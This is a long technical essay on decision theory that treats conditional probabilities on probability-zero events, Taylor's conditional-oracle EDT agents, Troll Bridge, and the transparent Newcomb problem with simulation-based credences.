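The integral is a weighted average multiplied by the probability of G. Suppose the agent who may press a button at any instant in the next minute is equally likely to press it in any two periods of the same length. When she presses it, a machine gives her a prize with a probability equal to the fraction of the minute that has passed. In the first half of the minute this probability averages 1/4, so the probability that she presses then and wins is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. Assigning much higher probabilities of winning across that half would have given the wrong total. We could still change the probability at a single instant without affecting any total, unless we require the probabilities to vary continuously over time.

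The answer can depend on the partition, as the Borel-Kolmogorov paradox shows. Suppose a point picked at random from the Earth's surface turns out to be on the great circle that passes through Greenwich and both poles. What is the probability that it is within 30 degrees of the equator? We can treat this circle as a member of either of two families:

| Family of circles | Space between neighbouring circles | Distribution along the Greenwich circle | Within 30 degrees |
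|---|---|---|---|
| Great circles through both poles | Widest at the equator, nothing at the poles | Density ½ cos φ at latitude φ | 1/2 |
| Circles parallel to the Greenwich circle | The same width all the way round | Uniform | 1/3 |

Myrvold (2014), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, derives both distributions by assuming that they vary continuously from one circle to the next. On the first, the probability that the point is within 30 degrees of the equator is ½ × (sin 30° − sin(−30°)) = 1/2. On the second, it is the fraction of the circle within that range, 60/180 = 1/3. If a bet costs 40 cents and pays $1 when the point is within 30 degrees of the equator, an agent who thinks of the first family should accept it and an agent who thinks of the second should decline, even though both have learned the same fact about the point. Both distributions give the same answer to Hájek's question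 about the western hemisphere, because each assigns probability 1/2 to half of a great circle.

Kolmogorov concluded that we shouldn't speak of probability conditional on a single isolated hypothesis of probability zero. Easwaran, whom Myrvold quotes, says instead that conditional probability depends on the proposition, the condition and the partition.

A Popper function gives the same conditional probability whatever the partition. If it treats all rotations of the Earth alike, the probability that a random point is within 30 degrees of the equator is 1/3 conditional on any great circle through the poles. But the unconditional probability is 1/2, because half of the Earth's surface is in that band. An agent with this function would pay 40 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the point is in the band, then sell the bet for 35 cents whichever great circle she learned the point was on. Kolmogorov's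 averaging requirement excludes this behaviour. It also can't happen when there are only finitely many alternatives, because the axioms for Popper functions then ensure that the unconditional probability is the weighted average of the conditional ones.

In *Conditional Probabilities*, Easwaran calls the probabilities of states given acts "action probabilities". He observes that the acts form a partition, since the agent is certain to perform exactly one of them. This seems to help evidentialists choose a partition, because the agent can use her list of options and doesn't have to choose among families of circles.

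This works for the agent with the button, but not for the agent with the two bills. With finitely many acts, as Myrvold's derivation shows, Kolmogorov's requirement reduces to

P(S and A) = P(S given A) × P(A)

If P(A) is zero, the rule P(S and A) = P(S given A) × P(A) reduces to 0 = P(S given A) × 0, which holds for any value of P(S given A). An agent who is certain that she will take the $5 can therefore give any value to her probability of gaining $10 given that she takes the $10. Continuity doesn't constrain this value either, since no series of intermediate acts leads from one bill to the other. Kolmogorov's method constrains the conditional probabilities when an act has probability zero because there are too many options for each to have positive probability, but it is as permissive as Popper's axioms when the agent has ruled the act out.

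### Conflicting intuitions

Myrvold thinks that probabilities conditional on events of probability zero are mostly more trouble than they are worth. He doubts even the answer of one half for the dart. If the dart's position X is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, its square root Y has density 2y. "X is 1/4 or 3/4" is the same event as "Y is 1/2 or √3/2". The density of X makes the two points equally likely, but the density of Y makes the higher point √3 times as likely as the lower one, which gives the lower one a probability of about 0.37.

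We can avoid the contradiction by treating all points in any finite set as equally likely, whatever the distribution, as long as no single point has positive probability. But if the distribution is sharply peaked around 1/2, we would still have to call 1/2 and 9/10 equally likely given that the result was one of them, which many people would find odd.

Myrvold's other main example is Cian Dorr's Eternal Coin, a fair coin tossed every day throughout an infinite past and future. Let the odds of "heads on every past day" against "heads on every future day" be p to f, both positive. Let h be the probability of heads today given heads on every past day, and k the probability of heads today given heads on every future day.

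The odds of "heads on every past day" against "heads today and on every future day" are p to kf. Tomorrow, the first phrase will include today's toss and the second won't, so the odds will be hp to f. If it makes no difference which day it is, these odds must be equal, so hk = 1. Since neither h nor k can exceed 1, both must be 1. Given that the coin landed heads on every past day, we would then have to be certain that it lands heads today, although it is fair and the tosses are independent. Dorr accepts this result, but Myrvold would rather leave these conditional probabilities undefined.

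He adds that statisticians can do without such probabilities, because every real experiment has only finitely many distinguishable results. They can still use functions that look like probabilities given an exact value, but only as tools for calculation. He accepts conditions of probability zero where the problem singles out a partition, and asks anyone who uses other such conditions to specify the conditional probabilities they mean and their values.

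An evidentialist can't leave the value of a rejected act undefined. But she can meet Myrvold's request more easily than most, since she needs only the probabilities of the relevant states given each of her options. None of the options includes another, so she can specify these probabilities separately without the kind of conflict that arises in the Eternal Coin case. She still has to justify the values she gives them.

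### Comparing events of probability zero

In *The Impossibility of Generating Comparative Probabilities from Primitive Conditional Probabilities*, Pruss challenges the idea that conditional probability is fundamental. He asks whether objective conditional probabilities contain all the information about which events are more likely than others. Some examples suggest that they do. A dart hitting the exact centre of a target and the contradiction 0 = 1 both have probability zero, but given that one of them is true, the dart hit has probability 1. Similarly, a fair spinner seems 1.6 times as likely to stop on a multiple of 5 degrees as on a multiple of 8, because there are 72 multiples of 5 and 45 of 8, and conditional probabilities can express this ratio.

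Pruss proves that no general rule can rank events using only their conditional probabilities and logical relations and still satisfy some plausible axioms. Two of these are that every possible event ranks above an impossible one, and that adding a third event that overlaps neither of two events to both of them never changes how they compare. He also considers rankings that leave some events incomparable. If the conditional probabilities for a fair spinner are the same however we turn it, such a ranking can't even count the two halves of the circle as equally likely.

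An example shows why symmetry causes trouble. If we mark a point on the dial, then another one radian further round, and so on forever, no two marks coincide, because no whole number of radians makes a whole number of turns. Rotating the set of marks by one radian gives the same set without its first mark. Conditional probabilities that are symmetrical under rotation make the two sets equally likely, but the ranking has to place the smaller set lower because it leaves out a possible outcome. The ranking therefore has to break a symmetry that the conditional probabilities preserve, and those probabilities provide no basis for choosing how.

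This counts against Hájek's claim that conditional probability is the fundamental notion. It is less of a problem for EDT, which needs probabilities of states given acts but doesn't have to rank every event of probability zero. But it can matter when nothing else separates two options. If someone offers the agent a free ticket that pays $1 if the dart hits the exact centre, accepting and declining both have a value of zero under a Popper function, so EDT leaves her indifferent. With infinitesimals the ticket is worth ε dollars and she should take it, though Pruss suspects that infinitesimals add detail that corresponds to nothing real. He suggests, among other alternatives, treating comparisons as basic alongside conditional probabilities. This would give her a reason to take the ticket, but he finds such combinations inelegant.

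## Limits of agents that err less and less

Popper functions let an agent give a rejected act a value, but don't determine what that value is. To determine it, we can consider agents who take the act with some positive probability, so that the ratio formula applies, and let that probability approach zero. If their values for the act approach a limit, we use that limit as the act's value for the agent who never takes it.

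### The trembling hand

The idea comes from game theory. As in Hammond's example, some Nash equilibria are equilibria only because the players are certain that nobody will make a mistake. In *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games* (1975), the economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test. It uses sequences of cases that approach the equilibrium, where in each case every player takes every available act with positive probability. The equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if, for at least one such sequence, each player's equilibrium strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies in every case.

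Suppose two partners must each sign or refuse a contract that pays each $10 if both sign and nothing otherwise. Both refusing is a Nash equilibrium, because neither gains by signing alone. But if the other partner signs by mistake with probability q, signing is worth 10q dollars and refusing nothing. Signing is better for every positive q, so only the equilibrium in which both sign passes the test.

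The advantage of signing shrinks to zero as q does, so the test works only because it compares the acts before taking the limit. *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Games Using Knowledge-Based Programs* expresses this with infinitesimals, using results from Halpern. Capturing Selten's test requires letting expected utilities be hyperreal numbers instead of rounding them to real ones. Signing is then worth 10ε, which is more than zero.

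An evidentialist has to consider her own mistakes, because the value she assigns to an act depends on what is true in the cases where she takes it. This differs from Selten's model, where players tremble independently and each needs to consider only the others' mistakes.

### What a conditional oracle answers

Jessica Taylor adapted the idea to EDT in 2018, in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*. Her agent is a program that can consult a conditional oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. A question names four programs, each of which outputs 0 or 1, and asks whether

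P(m1 = 1 given n1 = 1) > P(m2 = 1 given n2 = 1)

An evidentialist choosing between two bills needs the answer to just one such question. Let W be a program for the agent's whole world, which outputs 1 if the agent wins. The agent asks whether W = 1 is more probable given that it takes the $10 than given that it takes the $5. If the answer is yes, it takes the $10, and otherwise it takes the $5. Taking the $10 counts as winning and taking the $5 as losing. (Taylor represents intermediate payoffs by intermediate chances of winning.)

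Taylor considers only finitely many programs, so there are finitely many questions. An oracle is a complete list of yes-or-no answers to them, so there are finitely many possible oracles too. She puts a probability distribution over these lists, and a single draw supplies the answers for every program in the world. The distribution therefore determines how likely the agent is to take each bill, and the questions are about these same probabilities.

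### Fully mixed and reflective distributions

Let Q be the distribution that determines the facts and Q′ the distribution that supplies the answers. Q "weakly leads to" Q′ if Q′ answers every question about Q correctly. Taylor's condition avoids division by comparing two products, calculated with Q:

P(m1 = 1 and n1 = 1) × P(n2 = 1) and P(m2 = 1 and n2 = 1) × P(n1 = 1)

Q′ must answer, with probability 1, yes if the left product is larger and no if it is smaller. If n1 = 1 or n2 = 1 has probability zero, both products are zero and any answer counts as correct.

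Let x be the probability that Q answers yes to the agent's question, which is also the probability that the agent takes the $10. If x is strictly between 0 and 1, the agent is certain to win given that it takes the $10 and certain to lose given that it takes the $5, so the correct answer is yes. If x is 0 or 1, any answer is allowed, so "always $5" and "always $10" are both fixed points.

To exclude "always $5", Taylor restricts the answers allowed in these extreme cases. A distribution is fully mixed if it gives every possible oracle a positive probability. Since some oracles answer yes to the agent's question and others answer no, an agent with a fully mixed distribution has some chance of taking each bill. In Taylor's stricter sense, Q "leads to" Q′ if some sequence of fully mixed distributions approaches Q while the distributions they weakly lead to approach Q′. Q also leads to any weighted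 average of such distributions Q′. Q is reflective if it leads to itself.

| Chance that the agent takes the $10 | Chance of a yes that accuracy allows | Chance of a yes that Taylor's limit allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | anything from 0 to 1 | 1 |
| strictly between 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | anything from 0 to 1 | 1 |

A solution must have the same number in the left column as in the answers column. Accuracy alone allows 0 and 1, but the limit allows only 1. The table also shows why Taylor couldn't simply require the solution itself to be fully mixed. A fully mixed distribution gives the agent some chance of taking the $5, while the correct answer is always to take the $10, so no fully mixed distribution is accurate about itself.

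Her proof that the agent takes the $10 follows the same reasoning. If Q is reflective, it is an average of limits of distributions that fully mixed distributions weakly lead to. Under each fully mixed distribution, the agent takes each bill with positive probability, so both conditional probabilities exist, and they are 1 for the $10 and 0 for the $5. Any distribution that a fully mixed one weakly leads to must therefore assign probability 1 to the answer yes. Limits and averages preserve this property, so Q has it too, and the agent takes the $10.

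"Always $5" disappears because the slightest chance of taking the $10 changes the correct answer from no to yes. "Always $10" survives because nearby agents also get the advice to take the $10. Taylor describes her theory as a search for a "not-extremely-unstable" equilibrium and compares it to Selten's. Her agent takes the $10 with a probability of exactly 1, so it never has to explore. It could also assign a value to opening a red door in Demski's Scary Door problem without ever opening one.

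### Why a reflective distribution exists

Taylor proves that a reflective distribution exists for every finite set of programs that always halt and make queries only about one another.

The difficulty is that correct answers can jump. Suppose a demon rewards the agent only for taking whichever of two acts the agent was less likely to take, and let x be the agent's probability of taking Act 1. The correct probability of taking Act 1 is 1 if x is below 1/2 and 0 if x is above 1/2, so it jumps from 1 to 0 without ever equalling x.

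Kakutani's fixed-point theorem can handle such jumps because it applies to functions that assign a set of values to a point. As x approaches 1/2, the limit is 1 from below and 0 from above. Taylor's averages include every value between these limits, including 1/2, so the agent can take each act half the time.

To apply the theorem, Taylor has to show that every Q leads to at least one distribution, that the set of distributions it leads to is convex (it contains all averages of its members), and that the map's graph contains all its limits. The last condition takes the place of continuity. *Finding reflective oracle distributions using a Kakutani map*, which deals with a related kind of oracle, describes such a map as a lot like a continuous one.

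To show that Q leads to something, Taylor mixes it with a fully mixed distribution in the proportions 1 − 1/n and 1/n. Each mixture weakly leads to some distribution, since one can choose a correct answer to each question separately. These distributions lie in a bounded, finite-dimensional space, so some subsequence of them converges, and Q leads to the limit of that subsequence. The set of distributions that Q leads to is convex because the definition includes averages, and a further argument shows that the condition on limits still holds when they are included. By Kakutani's theorem, some Q then leads to itself. Taylor also proves that every reflective distribution is accurate in the weaker sense, so the stricter definition loses no accuracy. She left open whether the result extends to infinitely many programs.

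### Infinitesimal exploration

Demski at first doubted that anything built from limits was fundamental enough to belong in a theory of rationality. The connection between Popper functions and hyperreal probabilities reassured him, since it suggests that any reasonable way of conditioning on events of probability zero will resemble a limit. He describes Taylor's agent as one that explores if a random positive real number is smaller than some infinitesimal. No positive real number is that small, so the agent never explores.

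He also compares it to an agent that learns from an endless series of agents who explore less and less. Each agent in the series still takes the worse bill with some real probability, so Taylor's agent differs systematically from every agent it learns from. Demski suspects that someone could design a problem to exploit this. Taylor mentions the related weakness that the nearby oracles are not reflective. When the agent evaluates an act it never takes, it relies on cases in which the oracle may be giving every program in the world wrong answers.

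Some real learning programs also explore less over time. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied programs that learn a value for each act, and proved that in Newcomb-like problems any policy they converge to is ratifiable. Suppose such a program nearly always takes one box, and the predictor knows its policy but can't foresee when it will explore. Exploration then acts like the slips in Jeffrey's test, so the program learns that taking two boxes usually pays $1,001,000 and moves away from one-boxing.

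Taylor's agent would take one box if the predictor runs the agent's own program. The predictor and the agent use the same draw of the oracle, so if a wrong answer leads the agent to take both boxes, the predictor has foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. Taking both boxes is therefore worth $1,000 in every fully mixed case, and so in the limit. As with Jeffrey's test, the result depends on whether the predictor foresees the agent's errors.

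### The cosmic ray again

*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) gives a simplified version of the cosmic-ray case. Eve, an evidentialist, can take $1 or $100. There is a vanishingly small chance that a cosmic ray will reverse her choice, in which case she must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. If Eve almost always takes the $1, she expects to lose $900 by taking the $100, so she keeps taking the $1.

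Suppose that she could also take the $100 through a harmless error. If the error has probability e and the ray has probability c, then, as with the two bills,

V($100) = 100 − 1,000 × c/(c + e)

With infinitesimals, the value depended on the relative sizes of the two chances. Here the limit depends on how fast e and c shrink:

| How the chances shrink | Limit of V($100) |
|---|---|
| e = 1/n and c = 1/n² | $100 |
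| e = 1/n and c = 1/n | −$400 |
| e = 1/n² and c = 1/n | −$900 |
| The first row for odd n, the third for even n | none |

In every row, Eve's chance of taking the $100 approaches zero. The last row shows that a sequence need not converge. We could take a convergent subsequence, as in Taylor's existence proof, but the result would depend on which one we chose, since the odd terms give $100 and the even terms give −$900.

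Taylor's construction can give the right answer here, depending on what counts as the act. Her agent conditions on its program outputting a particular choice. If the ray strikes after the program has finished and only redirects Eve's hand, it doesn't change the output. In the fully mixed cases, the program outputs "$100" because of a wrong answer from the oracle, and Eve is almost certainly healthy, so the $100 is worth close to $100.

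If the question is instead about the bill Eve physically takes, the ray matters again, because the problem fixes its probability while the chance of a wrong answer from the oracle shrinks to zero. V($100) then approaches −$900, and "always $1" is reflective. The construction therefore solves the problem only if we consider errors in the advice to a healthy agent and exclude damage to the agent. An evidentialist who evaluates only acts that result from deliberation could defend excluding damage, but taking the limit doesn't determine whether to exclude it.

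### Threats that nobody carries out

Taylor's original agent can choose between only two acts. To handle three, she splits it into two smaller agents. The first either takes the first act or passes control to the second, which chooses between the remaining two. The first agent might refuse to pass control because it expects the second to choose badly. Taylor thought that fully mixed distributions would prevent this, but she corrected herself in a comment on the post after finding a case in which the second agent does choose badly.

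With her payoffs converted to dollars, the first agent can stop, for $0, or pass. If it passes, the second agent chooses between $5 and $10. The answers that a single draw of the oracle gives the two agents might have these probabilities, where δ is small:

| First agent | Second agent | Probability | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | $5 | 1 − δ − 2δ² | $5 |
| Stop | $10 | δ | $0 |
| Pass | $10 | δ² | $10 |
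| Stop | $5 | δ² | $0 |

The expected payoff given that the second agent chooses $10 is 10δ²/(δ + δ²) = 10δ/(1 + δ), which is close to zero. The expected payoff given that it chooses $5 is close to $5, so it chooses $5. The first agent does better by passing than by stopping, so it passes. As δ goes to zero, the distribution approaches "pass, then $5", which the correct answers also recommend. The solution is therefore reflective, although both agents want the same thing and $10 is available.

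It is as if the first agent threatened to stop if the second chose the $10. Taylor calls such threats irrational and notes that they can matter even though they have probability zero. She suggests letting the oracle choose directly among three or more answers. This would help with a single choice, but she still considers the problem serious for multi-step decisions and for games in which the players share a goal. In this example, the second agent could also avoid the mistake by conditioning on having received control, since it would then be choosing between a certain $5 and a certain $10.

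The same thing happens between separate players. In 2003, Spohn defined a dependency equilibrium as a limit of fully mixed distributions where each player's acts maximize her conditional expected payoff in the limit. A theorem in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) shows that this definition is permissive. A combination of strategies is a dependency equilibrium if there is some other way for the players to behave that would leave anyone who departs from the combination no better off, whatever she does. The proof chooses a sequence of distributions in which, when a player departs from the combination, the others nearly always behave in that other way.

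In the prisoner's dilemma, the sequence of beliefs that Meulemans and colleagues used makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but mutual defection is one too. Even partners who both refuse to sign are in a dependency equilibrium, since *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) shows that every Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium in games with two players and two acts each. We can choose a sequence in which, if one partner signs, the other signs with probability only δ. Signing is then worth 10δ, which ties with refusing in the limit. Taylor's oracle would still recommend signing, because it compares the acts before the limit, as Selten's test does.

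Taylor's definition guarantees that a rejected act has a value, but it doesn't require agents to behave sensibly in the rare cases that determine this value. An agent can follow the rules and still behave absurdly, as long as the probability of its doing so tends to zero.

### Troll Bridge

Taylor also asked whether a Troll Bridge problem could defeat her theory. Demski explains these problems in *Troll Bridge*, where he credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 0 for not crossing. A troll blows up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, in which case the agent gets −10.

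In the version for an evidentialist, the agent follows a "chicken rule" of taking any act to which it gives probability zero. Otherwise it takes the act with the higher expected value, and stays if they are tied. The dumb reason for crossing is the chicken rule. Let H be the sentence "if I cross, I get −10", and suppose the agent can prove H. It then values crossing at −10 and staying at 0, so it could cross only because of the chicken rule. The troll would then blow up the bridge, so H is true. The agent can carry out this reasoning itself, so it can prove that if H is provable, H is true. By Löb's theorem it can therefore prove H, and it stays.

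The agent would stay even if the explosion meant losing only a millionth of a unit, because it treats the explosion as certain if it crosses. Yet it seems it could cross and collect 10. Random exploration doesn't help if the troll also punishes exploratory crossings. Demski reports that one kind of learning agent may cross safely for a long time, then discover the proof and stop crossing.

Some commentators don't think this counts against the agent. One reader suggested that the reasoning is sane, since an agent that crosses would have to be inconsistent. Demski replied that a chess player has to work out where a move leads before she can call it insane. If she assumes that only a madwoman would play it, she may reject a good move. *Musings on Exploration* argues that the problem is unfair, because the troll punishes the experiments an agent needs to learn what its acts cause. In *My Current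 Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski adds that somewhat looser logical reasoning can happen to block the proof.

Taylor's agent has no chicken rule, so this proof doesn't apply to it directly. But suppose a simpler troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent's chance of crossing was below one half. Agents who almost never cross are then blown up when they do, so they should stay, and "never cross" passes the test of limits. "Always cross" passes too, because agents who nearly always cross do so safely. In the original Troll Bridge the agent is bound to refuse, whereas here crossing is also allowed, so this example doesn't answer Taylor's question. But it does show that the bad solution to the five-and-ten problem disappears only because the $10 is still worth $10 to an agent who was unlikely to take it.

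### Later work on reflective oracles

More recent work on reflective oracles has mostly avoided zero probabilities instead of taking limits. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) uses an oracle that receives a program, a history of bits and a number p, and answers whether the program's chance of outputting 1 next is above p. If the chance is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, which prevents paradoxes. The paper then combines all the hypotheses these programs can express into one predictor, giving more weight to simpler ones. One hypothesis is that the bits come from a fair coin, so every finite history gets a positive probability. The theory of Meulemans and colleagues includes a random universe for the same reason.

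If an agent's acts were among the bits, this predictor would give each of them a defined value. However, Kusum's guarantees limit how much worse the predictor can do than a rival hypothesis on the sequence that actually occurs, so they barely constrain what it predicts about taking a $10 bill that the agent never takes. She also allows a hypothesis to have arbitrary conditional probabilities after histories to which it gives probability zero, since these don't affect the probability of any history. This doesn't harm prediction, but it leaves the value of a rejected act as open as Popper's axioms do.

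Approximation raises a further difficulty. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* (2025) uses reflective oracles for agents who play games, and shows that a computer can approximate its solution arbitrarily closely. Taylor's oracle compares exact probabilities, but an approximate one makes small errors, and *Musings on Exploration* points out that dividing by a small probability magnifies them. Suppose the agent takes the $10 with a probability of one in a million, and its estimate of the probability that it takes the $10 and wins is too low by one in a million. It will then calculate that it has no chance of winning if it takes the $10, when it is certain to win. To reach the right limit, the errors in the agent's estimates have to shrink faster than its probability of taking the act.

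## The transparent Newcomb problem

In the transparent Newcomb problem, the agent can see what both boxes contain before she chooses. What she sees rules out one of her acts, even if she knows nothing about how she decides. This differs from the five-and-ten problem, where she gives an act probability zero because she knows how she decides.

Demski's version, from *CDT=EDT=UDT*, has a small glass box containing $100 and a large glass box that may contain $1,000. Before the agent chooses, a predictor runs a perfect simulation of her in which both boxes are full. What the simulated agent does determines what the real agent finds:

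| At two full boxes, the simulated agent takes | The real agent finds the large box | Most the real agent can get |
|---|---|---|
| The large box only | Full | $1,100 |
| Both boxes | Empty | $100 |

The agent now sees two full boxes. Should she take one or both?

The problem stays consistent because the simulated boxes are always full. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) discusses versions in which the predictor forecasts what the agent will actually do. A contrary agent, who takes only the large box if it is empty and takes both if it is full, would make every such forecast wrong. Demski's predictor only has to know how this agent would respond to full boxes. She would take both, so the predictor leaves the large box empty.

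### A zero that exploration doesn't remove

Suppose that before she looks, the agent is 60% confident that she would take only the large box if she saw it full. Ignoring the simulation for now, her credences are 0.6 in "full, and takes one", 0 in "full, and takes both", and 0.4 in "empty". In the ordinary Newcomb problem with an infallible predictor, the zero was harmless because it was in the numerator. Here the agent has already seen that the large box is full, so to evaluate taking both boxes she must condition on "full, and takes both". This puts the zero in the denominator, so the value of taking both is undefined. Being less sure of what she would do wouldn't help, because her credence in "full, and takes both" is zero whatever the other two credences are.

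There is a case for setting the missing value at either $1,100 or $100. The higher figure may seem obvious because the money is in plain view. But anyone who would take both boxes makes that choice only in the simulation, and the real agent then gets $100.

Exploration doesn't give a positive probability to taking both boxes when the large box is full, because a perfect simulation includes any exploratory choice. If a random number generator is about to make the agent take both boxes, the predictor foresees this and leaves the large box empty.

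Under the milder exploration rule, an agent refuses any act it is very confident it will take. When the agent sees the full box, it becomes certain that it will take only that box, so the rule makes it take both. Demski had expected EDT to recommend taking both boxes here, but he calls this "a really weird reason" to do so. The predictor foresees the choice, so the rule costs the real agent $900. Demski allows that the rule may be at fault.

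An agent doesn't learn the missing value from experience either. Demski considers an agent that learns by logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements in which imaginary traders bet on them. The agent sees a full box only in rounds where it takes one box, so it becomes nearly certain that it always takes one box when it sees a full one, and it never tests the value it assigns to taking both. If its designer includes a rich trader who bets that taking both would be catastrophic, the agent takes one box. If the trader bets that taking both would be wonderful, the agent would take both, so it sees a full box only when it is about to explore by taking one, and it remains nearly certain that it takes one box whenever it sees a full one.

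Demski thinks the agent has the evidence it needs. It could run its own program on the input "full box" to find out what it would do, and observe what happens in rounds where the answer is "take both". He had not found a way to turn this into a working decision procedure.

### The usual verdict

Most discussions assume a slightly fallible predictor and conclude that EDT recommends taking both boxes. As MacDermott and colleagues explain, the agent already knows what the boxes contain, so her act gives her no further evidence about it. With Demski's amounts, taking both is worth $1,100 and taking one is worth $1,000.

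*Functional Decision Theory* reaches the same verdict, assuming that the agent gives two-boxing a nonzero probability. Its formal definition of EDT excludes acts with probability zero from the comparison. If the predictor is perfect, an agent who sees a full box can therefore consider only one act, which is to take that box alone. If the predictor had an error rate of even one in a trillion, she would take both.

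This convention happens to make her richer here, but it doesn't rule out the bad solution to the five-and-ten problem. The paper cites Wolfgang Spohn's observation that sufficiently extreme prior credences can make an evidentialist do anything.

### Two small doubts

An agent who wants to give taking both boxes a positive probability can suppose that she might be inside the simulation or that the predictor might have made a mistake. The following illustrative calculation shows that these two possibilities support different choices.

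Let δ be the chance that the predictor errs and shows a full box to someone who would take both. Let s be the agent's credence, before she considers what she sees, that she is in the simulation. Assume that both are very small, and that she cares only about how much money the real agent gets. Someone who takes both boxes when they are full is either in the simulation or the beneficiary of an error, so

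P(simulated given full boxes and takes both) ≈ s/(s + δ)

If she is simulated, taking both boxes leaves the real agent with $100. If she is real, she gets $1,100. Therefore

V(both) ≈ (100s + 1,100δ)/(s + δ)

Taking only the large box is worth about $1,000 in either case. It is the better act if 100s + 1,100δ < 1,000s + 1,000δ, which simplifies to s > δ/9.

| Credence in being simulated (s) | Chance of an error (δ) | P(simulated given full boxes and takes both) | V(both) | Better act |
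|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million | 0 | $1,100 | Take both |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 0.1% | $1,099 | Take both |
| 1 in 9 million | 1 in a million | 10% | $1,000 | Either |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 50% | $600 | Take one |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | 99.9% | $101 | Take one |
| ε² | ε | infinitely close to 0 | about $1,100 | Take both |
| ε | ε² | infinitely close to 1 | about $100 | Take one |

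The verdict depends on the ratio of two quantities that the agent regards as negligible, even if both are infinitesimal. With a Popper function, she could set aside her doubts and directly choose a probability of being simulated given that she takes both boxes. She would then have to decide whether that probability was above or below 10%.

Unlike the case of the two bills, this one has no agreed answer we can use to check a proposed ratio. The predictor's record doesn't determine the ratio either, because a million correct forecasts suggest that δ is at most a few in a million but provide no evidence about s.

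### Is the simulation part of the problem?

Demski finds it natural to represent the agent as unsure whether she is in the simulation. If she is unsure, seeing a full box doesn't make her certain of her own act, or even that there is a full box. Ordinary conditionalization would make her certain of both, so she has to distinguish "the box looks full" from "the box is full" and update only on the first.

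In Demski's version, this uncertainty seems to come from the case itself. He describes a simulated agent who sees two full boxes, and because the simulation is perfect, nothing in her experience shows that she isn't real. The agent therefore has no good reason to make s negligible. If s is one half and the predictor never errs, only a simulated agent can take both boxes when they are full, so V(both) is $100 and the agent should take one box. The ratio formula gives this answer without infinitesimals, because "looks full, and takes both" now has positive probability.

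But a predictor could work without simulating anyone, for example by studying the agent's genes or the choices of similar people, so doubts about being simulated add an assumption to the problem. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) suggest that perhaps the agent should still think she might be the prediction. One possible justification is that whether she identifies with something should depend only on how it functions, and an accurate prediction matches her behaviour exactly. This is hard to accept if the prediction is a word on a slip of paper, because a written word has no experience of seeing the boxes.

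Even without that argument, she might give a tiny credence to the hypothesis that the predictor secretly uses simulations. If the predictor errs only once in a trillion cases, a credence of just over one in nine trillion is enough to make one-boxing better. A far-fetched hypothesis then seems to determine an ordinary choice. An evidentialist can answer that if she did take both boxes, she would need to explain how that had happened, and the simulation hypothesis would be a more plausible explanation than an error.

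The threshold for one-boxing is almost the same if a simulated agent would not care about the real one. Suppose she cares only about what she herself receives, and gets nothing if she is simulated. Taking both is then bad news for a different reason, since it suggests that she is a simulation. V(both) is about 1,100δ/(s + δ), so one-boxing is better when s exceeds δ/10.

Causalists had already used the idea to justify taking one box. Cooper and colleagues credit it to several writers, including Radford Neal, Scott Aaronson and Jessica Taylor. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, a causalist who is 50% confident that she is simulated expects to gain 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500 by taking only the opaque box rather than both, because if she is simulated, her choice causes the predictor to fill it.

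To justify one-boxing, a causalist needs a much higher credence that she is simulated than an evidentialist does. With Demski's amounts, one-boxing gains $900 for the real agent if she is simulated and loses $100 if she isn't, so the causalist must be more than 10% confident that she is simulated before she acts. The evidentialist can start with a negligible credence, because taking both boxes would be evidence that she is simulated.

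Even when the story includes simulations, it is disputed how confident the agent should be that she is simulated. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor who tosses a coin, fills the box at random if it lands heads, and runs a simulation if it lands tails. On one view, the agent learns nothing about the coin from facing the boxes, since she would face them either way. Tails then has probability 1/2, which she divides equally between being simulated and being real, so her probability of being simulated is 1/4. On the other view, she gives equal probability to each occasion on which she might be choosing. There is one after heads and two after tails, so her probability of being simulated is 1/3. The same disagreement arises in the Sleeping Beauty problem, where someone wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss and can't remember any earlier waking.

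Cooper and colleagues prove that suitable credences about who one is can always make the policy that is best in advance acceptable to CDT if predictions vary smoothly with the agent's probability of each act. This may be impossible if predictions can jump. Cooper and colleagues describe a problem in which no reasonable credences about who one is make the best policy acceptable. To count as reasonable, these credences must, among other conditions, give no probability to being in a situation that had probability zero in advance.

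Demski saw a further drawback in letting the agent doubt what she sees in this problem. She should then be able to doubt what she sees in other problems too, and this changes the advice in problems where no act has probability zero. At first he welcomed this as a way of unifying several decision theories. He no longer endorses that approach, though he stands by most of his observations about particular cases.

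### Evaluating policies before looking

The agent can avoid this zero probability without doubting what she sees if she chooses a policy before she looks. Nobody outside the simulation can see full boxes and take both, but someone can have the policy of taking both if they are full. Someone with that policy will find the large box empty and get $100, while someone with the policy of taking only the large box if it is full will get $1,000. If the agent gives each policy a positive probability, the values of both policies are defined and the second is better.

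MacDermott and colleagues call a theory that works this way updateless EDT. They stress that the agent must both evaluate policies instead of acts and stop conditioning on what she observes. If she waits until she has seen the full box, the combination of a full box and a policy of taking both has probability zero, and the problem returns. Updateless EDT also requires her to leave behind $100 that she can see. An evidentialist who wants the best news given everything she knows may regard this as giving up EDT rather than repairing it.

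*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) studies agents who make a series of choices, and distinguishes conditioning on the next action from conditioning on the whole future policy. The policy version of EDT still updates on the agent's observations. In one example, the agent faces the standard Newcomb problem with a 99% accurate predictor, but may first look into the opaque box.

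| Policy | Value conditioning on the next action | Value conditioning on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | $500,000 | $990,000 |
| Look, then take both | $501,000 | $11,000 |
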